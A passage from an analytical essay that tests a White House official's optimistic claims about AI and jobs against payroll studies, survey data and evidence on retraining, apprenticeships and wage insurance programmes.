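The evidence for Kratsios's small-business argument is thinner. The Census Bureau estimates that about 25 per cent of US workplaces now use AI. More than half of those with over 250 employees expect to be using it within six months, while growth in AI use has slowed among those with fewer than ten. So AI isn't currently spreading fastest among the firms he is most hopeful about. These figures also cover only use, so testing his claim would require comparing hiring at small firms that adopted AI with hiring at similar firms that did not.

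Goldman's comparison of employment across industries is evidence against Kratsios's view. Outside manufacturing, industries that use more AI have had weaker payroll growth, and higher adoption also goes with higher unemployment. Goldman calls the relationship statistically significant, but it's a correlation, and technology companies, which use the most AI, may have other reasons to hire less.

Goldman sees the damage mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that a late October memo said the effects had spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services. Wilkins also warns against blaming AI alone for the cuts, because there is little evidence that it has made workplaces more productive. If productivity gains in most workplaces are still well below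 the 25 per cent in the tax example, neither the job losses nor the new jobs from lower prices should be large yet.

A survey of workers gives Kratsios more support. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned YouGov to question 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Roughly 6 per cent said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and about 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement.

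These answers depend on what people believe about their employers' decisions. Three per cent of a workforce of around 160 million would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count of announced layoffs. Either companies rarely admit that AI was the reason, or many workers blame it wrongly, and probably both happen. The survey also misses applicants who never got an interview because an employer had decided not to hire. A promotion is good evidence that AI has complemented the person promoted, but weak evidence of how it affected whoever would otherwise have joined the team.

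### Young workers in exposed occupations

Most of the serious argument is about beginners. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare employment in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. In the November 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the less exposed ones, after the researchers controlled for changes affecting whole firms. Employment of experienced workers stayed steady. The result held when the researchers excluded technology companies and jobs that people can do remotely.

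The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks, not in those where it helps people do them. This suggests that the plan's sentence is right about some uses of AI and wrong about others, and a policy of "adoption, adoption, adoption" does not distinguish between them.

The researchers revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026 with data up to June. 冷眸 (2026) reported in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, a Chinese account of the revision, that on a simpler descriptive measure, employment in the exposed group had fallen 19 per cent behind the less exposed group, up from about 15 per cent in July 2025. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer people, and it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of young people had lost their jobs to AI.

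The revision also gave good reasons for caution. The gap narrows when the researchers account for education, and part of it opened before generative AI was widely used. It is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys, and the results depend more on the choice of statistical model when the researchers control for each firm's overall hiring. Brynjolfsson himself sees "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026).

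Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found little sign of harm to recent graduates' employment. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare the change in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with the change among older graduates and among young people without degrees. If AI were shutting new graduates out of work, their unemployment should have risen by more, but it did not rise significantly relative to either group. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed made the graduates' rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

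This is evidence against the more alarming predictions, although it covers a single summer. A survey reaches far fewer recent graduates than a payroll company does, so it could miss a modest effect. AI may also have hurt the comparison groups, particularly young people without degrees who work in customer service.

The two studies measure different outcomes. A graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a café is not counted in the exposed occupation in ADP's records, but is counted as employed in the household survey. If many graduates have taken jobs like this, both results could be right, and AI would have closed off a career path without making them unemployed. Heck (2026), in *Written Testimony of Justin Heck*, told a Senate subcommittee that such pathways were missing from a debate about whether AI augments or automates jobs.

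All this complicates Kratsios's hopes for schools. He has also argued that young Americans must be able to understand AI for the country to get its full benefits, according to New India Abroad's *AI must be demystified, says White House official*. Knowing how to use AI will help young applicants if employers want beginners who can work with it. It will help much less if employers use AI for the first drafts and spreadsheets that beginners used to do, since many of them learned the job that way. Most pupils who began AI lessons under the 2025 order have not yet reached the labour market, so there is no direct evidence on whether the lessons help them find work.

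### Low unemployment and the next recession

The national figures fit Kratsios's optimism reasonably well so far. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, well below the 10 to 20 per cent that Amodei thought possible within five years, though that period has not ended. Layoffs in September were about 1 per cent of payrolls, and in early November the four-week average of new unemployment claims was at a record low of 195,000.

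US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a rise of about 90,000, and revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the previous two months (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The unemployment rate fell partly because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so the average worker's pay bought less. If AI were already raising the value of most people's labour, one would expect pay to rise faster than prices, but tariffs, interest rates and much else affect wages too.

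Economists disagree about what the weak hiring means. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong", arguing that the economy was close to full employment and few people were left to hire. On this view, employers are short of workers, which is what Kratsios says about small businesses.

Goldman thinks the current calm in the job market is temporary. According to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the bank's economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers during the transition, and finds that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns. Many of the displaced workers would find other jobs rather than stay unemployed. The bank expects little change in 2027, when it forecasts 2.4 per cent growth and no recession.

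This theory is hard to test while the economy is growing, because it predicts few layoffs during growth. Kratsios's forecast is also hard to test, because he expects the workforce to adapt "in the fullness of time" and has not said how long that is. A recession would be a stricter test of both, because it would show whether employers in marketing and customer service hire people back afterwards and, if they don't, whether the new industries hire the people they let go.

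## Can retraining do what Kratsios's position asks of it?

Kratsios accepts that AI will displace some workers, and he relies on training, much of it run by employers, to get them into new jobs. He has called apprenticeships "a proven technique for upskilling". But upskilling is for people who still have a job, and nobody can start an apprenticeship until an employer hires them. An insurance clerk who has lost her job to software needs a new occupation and a firm willing to hire her. For Kratsios's position to work, training has to raise the earnings of people like her and reach a large share of them.

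The effect of retraining is hard to measure because people who sign up may be more motivated than those who don't, and many sign up at a low point, after which their earnings would have recovered anyway. The most reliable studies therefore use a lottery to decide who gets a place.

### Public retraining

The main national trial covered the Workforce Investment Act, the predecessor of the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) randomly assigned more than 35,000 job seekers in 28 randomly chosen areas to three levels of help, and followed them for 30 months. The first group could use only the basic services that job centres offer everybody. The second could also get "intensive" help, such as one-to-one sessions with staff. The third could get all of this and apply for funded training.

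Mathematica found that the one-to-one help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 per person over the follow-up period. Adding access to funded training brought no detectable further gain, and the researchers thought the effect of training was unlikely to grow later. This suggests that offering public training on top of good job-search help achieves little. In *Providing Disadvantaged Workers with Skills to Succeed in the Labor Market*, McConnell, Perez-Johnson and Berk identified two likely reasons: too many trainees drop out, and too many finish but find no job in the occupation they trained for. Mathematica's findings don't show that the courses were useless, because many people who could have had funded training never took it, while those without access could pay for a course themselves or find other funding.

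Other trials have found somewhat better results. *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, published by Anthropic and written by the independent researcher David Roodman and the company's economist Maxim Massenkoff, combined 56 randomised American studies. On average, the offer of a place raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. The government recovered more than half of its spending through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments. That is a respectable return on public money, but $1,000 a year would replace very little of a lost office salary.

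*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure. It compared workers in about 108,000 periods of federally funded training with similar workers who had received only job-search help. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI gained about $1,470 a quarter, or nearly $6,000 a year. But workers were not assigned to training by lottery, and the sample included only people with earnings in every quarter observed before and after the programme, so trainees who remained unemployed do not lower the average. The figure is therefore better evidence of how much training raises the earnings of people who find work than of whether it helps people find work.

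The closest precedent for helping people displaced by a particular economic change is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered training and income support to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes two evaluations with opposite results. In 2012 Mathematica estimated that the programme produced a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. After four years participants had almost caught up with comparable unemployed workers, but had not made up for the time they spent out of work while training. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman made use of the fact that some government investigators approved far more petitions than others, so approval depended partly on luck. He followed workers for longer and found that those who retrained earned about $50,000 more over ten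 years, although they gave up roughly $10,000 while studying.

Hyman's study is more convincing because it accounts better for differences between the people who got help and those who did not. It also suggests that short follow-ups, including the 30 months of the national trial, may miss some of the benefit. Even so, the programme reached few of the people it was meant for. Import competition from China eliminated as many as two million jobs, yet between 2004 and 2006 fewer than 50,000 workers a year entered training. The programme lapsed in 2022, and the second Trump administration has proposed to end it altogether.

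### What the better programmes do differently

Sector programmes train people for a specific industry where local employers are hiring. J-PAL (2022), a research centre specialising in randomised trials, reviewed four trials covering nine of these programmes and found large gains, mostly because graduates got better-paid jobs. The best programmes have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, according to Work Shift's *Reforms Worth Making*, an account of the Anthropic review. They screen applicants intensively, let employers help decide what to teach, and track which skills local firms need.

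Links to employers directly address the problem of trainees who finish a course and find no job in the field. But screening makes the trial results harder to generalise, because the lotteries include only applicants who passed it. The gains are real for that group, but nobody knows what the same course would do for the applicants the programme turned away. A government that wants to help everyone who loses a job can't be so selective.

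The successful programmes are also hard to copy. Attempts to replicate sector programmes have often failed, partly because it can take years to build relationships with employers. One organisation can repeat its own success, however. Straight Talk on Evidence reported that Year Up, one of the successful programmes, had large early effects at all eight of its sites. AEI's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* argues that expansion needs stable funding and enough time to produce results.

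Apprenticeships are the form of training most closely linked to employers. Deutsch, Kuehn and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Registered and Unregistered Apprenticeship*, studied two federal grant programmes that supported apprenticeships in manufacturing, information technology and health care. They compared apprentices with similar community college students and similar users of public employment offices a little over two years after enrolment. According to Mathematica, apprentices had much better employment and earnings, including in occupations outside construction.

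This is good evidence for Kratsios, but "proven" is a little strong. The researchers matched people on their previous earnings and background, but not on whatever persuaded an employer to hire one applicant over another. Every apprentice also started with a job, while many people in the comparison groups were still looking for one. Some apprentices already worked for the firm that trained them, which fits Kratsios's word "upskilling", but their results are weak evidence about people who have been laid off.

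Few displaced workers get this kind of training. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined over 23 million records from the current federal system. Apprenticeships had the best results, but only about 2 per cent of the system's training in 2023–24 involved one. Only about 5 per cent of all participants received any retraining. Among participants with good enough records, 45 per cent returned to their previous industry and 27 per cent to their previous occupation. That is a problem for workers whose occupation is disappearing, though it may be fine for those whose firm closed.

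### Would the results carry over to AI?

Retraining depends on the new job still being there when the course ends. The courses in the Anthropic review lasted six months on average and prepared people for jobs such as nursing aide, welder and IT support technician. Welding will probably change little in that time, but IT support might change a great deal, and someone who moves into it from bookkeeping could lose both occupations to AI. As Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge, this could happen even to workers who count as successes by their measure, because it favors moves into less routine work, which may be more exposed to AI.

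Hyman and colleagues found some evidence of this risk in data that end in 2023, before the newest systems existed. Among trainees from highly exposed occupations, those who aimed for another exposed occupation gained about 29 per cent less than those who chose something else. "Exposed" here means that AI could do the job's tasks, not that the job requires AI skills. Still, the result is a reason for displaced workers to be careful about which "AI jobs" they train for.

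The building trades are safer from AI for now, but many displaced office workers may be unable or unwilling to enter them. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 37.1 million Americans work in jobs highly exposed to AI. About 70 per cent of them are in occupations whose workers are generally well placed to change jobs, which supports Kratsios's confidence in American adaptability. But 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, have little capacity to adapt because of their age, savings, skills or location. Women hold 86 per cent of these jobs, and very few women work as electricians.

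The Anthropic review warns that sector programmes are not designed for highly paid professionals and that these workers may need years of retraining to recover their previous incomes.

Finally, the trials trained small numbers of people while employers were still hiring. If 50,000 former clerks in one region all train as medical assistants, they will compete with each other and wages may fall. Hyman and colleagues also found that the gains came mainly from years when employers were short of workers, and a sudden wave of layoffs would create the opposite conditions. But an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations suggested that such programmes do better when unemployment is high.

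### Why employers train too little

Kratsios said at the Milken Institute that he wants companies to do more of the retraining themselves, but there is an old economic reason why they may not. Suppose an insurer spends $8,000 teaching a clerk a skill that makes her work worth $6,000 more a year to any firm in town. A rival that paid nothing for the course can offer her almost $6,000 more. The insurer must match the offer or lose her, and either way it can't recover its $8,000. So each firm would rather hire clerks who are already trained than train its own.

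In practice people don't change jobs that easily, and firms do pay for some general training. Apprenticeships also reduce the problem, since apprentices accept lower pay while they learn. Abt Global's *Returns on apprenticeship investments* reports that most employers in its study gained more from apprenticeships than they spent on them. Kratsios could fairly cite this to companies, although firms that expected to lose money presumably never started a programme.

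AI may further weaken employers' incentive to train workers. Lee, Soroushian and colleagues suggest in *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* that an employer has good reason to help a worker adapt if AI takes over 20 to 30 per cent of her tasks, but much less if it takes over 70 to 80 per cent. They add that the tax system already favours investment in equipment over support for workers. An employer also gains little by training workers for jobs elsewhere when it is about to lay them off.

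A pledge does not change any of these costs, which may be why companies in the first-term Pledge mostly promised what they already planned to do. A pledge could help if all the competing firms in an industry signed and kept their promises, because poaching matters less when everyone trains, but someone would have to check that they kept them.

Tax incentives do lower the cost of training for firms, but they also pay for training that would have happened anyway. Suppose firms train 100 people a year and a credit of $2,000 per trainee raises this to 120. The government pays $240,000 for 20 extra trainees, or $12,000 each. It could save money by paying only for training above a firm's previous level, though this would require more paperwork. Large enough subsidies can increase the number of trainees. France more than doubled participation in apprenticeship, to a million, in five years.

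### A question of scale

The Labor Department's Industry-Driven Skills Training Fund, which Kratsios cited to the Senate, has at least $30 million. The table below is an illustration, not a forecast, of how many people that money could train at different costs per person. It also shows the cost of training 610,000 people, a tenth of the workers whom Manning and colleagues consider least able to adapt.

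| Cost per trainee | Trainees for $30 million | Cost of training 610,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 (rough average for a federal training voucher) | 12,000 | $1.5 billion |
| $5,000 (assumed) | 6,000 | $3.1 billion |
| $13,000 (average in the Anthropic review) | 2,300 | $7.9 billion |

At the assumed $5,000, the fund would train 6,000 people, about one in a thousand of the 6.1 million. Training 610,000, a tenth of them, would cost about six times the $500 million that the main federal programmes spend each year on training vouchers. The country could afford that, but if the training were only as effective as the average programme in the trials, it would put an extra 12,000 to 18,000 of those people in work. The Anthropic review concludes that such effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

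### Insurance as well as training

Most of the 2026 proposals add income support to training. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* combines apprenticeships with better unemployment insurance, and The Hill reports that it would also create federal wage insurance. Anthropic's proposals include training grants, wage insurance and looser occupational licensing, according to The Job's newsletter *Economic Stabilizers*. The AI Action Plan includes neither wage insurance nor higher unemployment benefits.

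Wage insurance pays people who take a worse-paid job part of the difference for a limited time. If a clerk who earned $50,000 finds a job at $38,000 and the scheme covers half the gap, she gets $6,000 a year on top of her wage. This rewards her for going back to work quickly, whereas unemployment benefit stops when she does. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a version for workers over 50, and Hyman and two colleagues compared people just above and below the age limit. According to Equitable Growth, eligibility made people 8 to 17 per cent more likely to be employed during the first two years and raised their total earnings by $18,000 over four years. The scheme returned more to the government than it cost. This is better evidence than there is for most training programmes, though it comes from workers of around 50. Wage insurance also does nothing for people who cannot find a job.

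Higher unemployment benefits would help those people, and would give others time to look for a suitable job or finish a course. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* proposes replacing more of a lost wage and offering several routes to retraining. Higher benefits would cost more, and some people could take longer to return to work. Unemployment benefits also don't normally help graduates who have never found a first job.

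Proposals also differ on whether to reserve help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* proposes insurance specifically for jobs lost to automation. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for improving the response to economic shocks of any kind, because nobody knows which workers AI will hurt. The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance supports the general approach. That programme required workers to show that imports had caused their job loss, and officials approved no applications in its first six years. Proving that AI caused a layoff would probably be harder, since employers often can't say whether it did.

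The case for leading with training is that only a better job can permanently restore lost income, while insurance can replace some of it for a time. The best sector programmes show that this is possible for some people. Training also makes sense if displacement turns out to be small, because employers already need more skilled workers. Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser, argues in Work Shift's account that early action would in that case have paid for "reforms worth making anyway". Private funders are also backing training. ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) describes RAISE US, a bipartisan non-profit with more than $500 million to spend on training with states and large employers.

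If training works best when employers are short of workers, as Hyman and colleagues found, it makes sense to expand and test it while unemployment is near 4 per cent. The Anthropic review similarly recommends rapidly expanding one leading programme for a specific group of workers and rigorously measuring the results.
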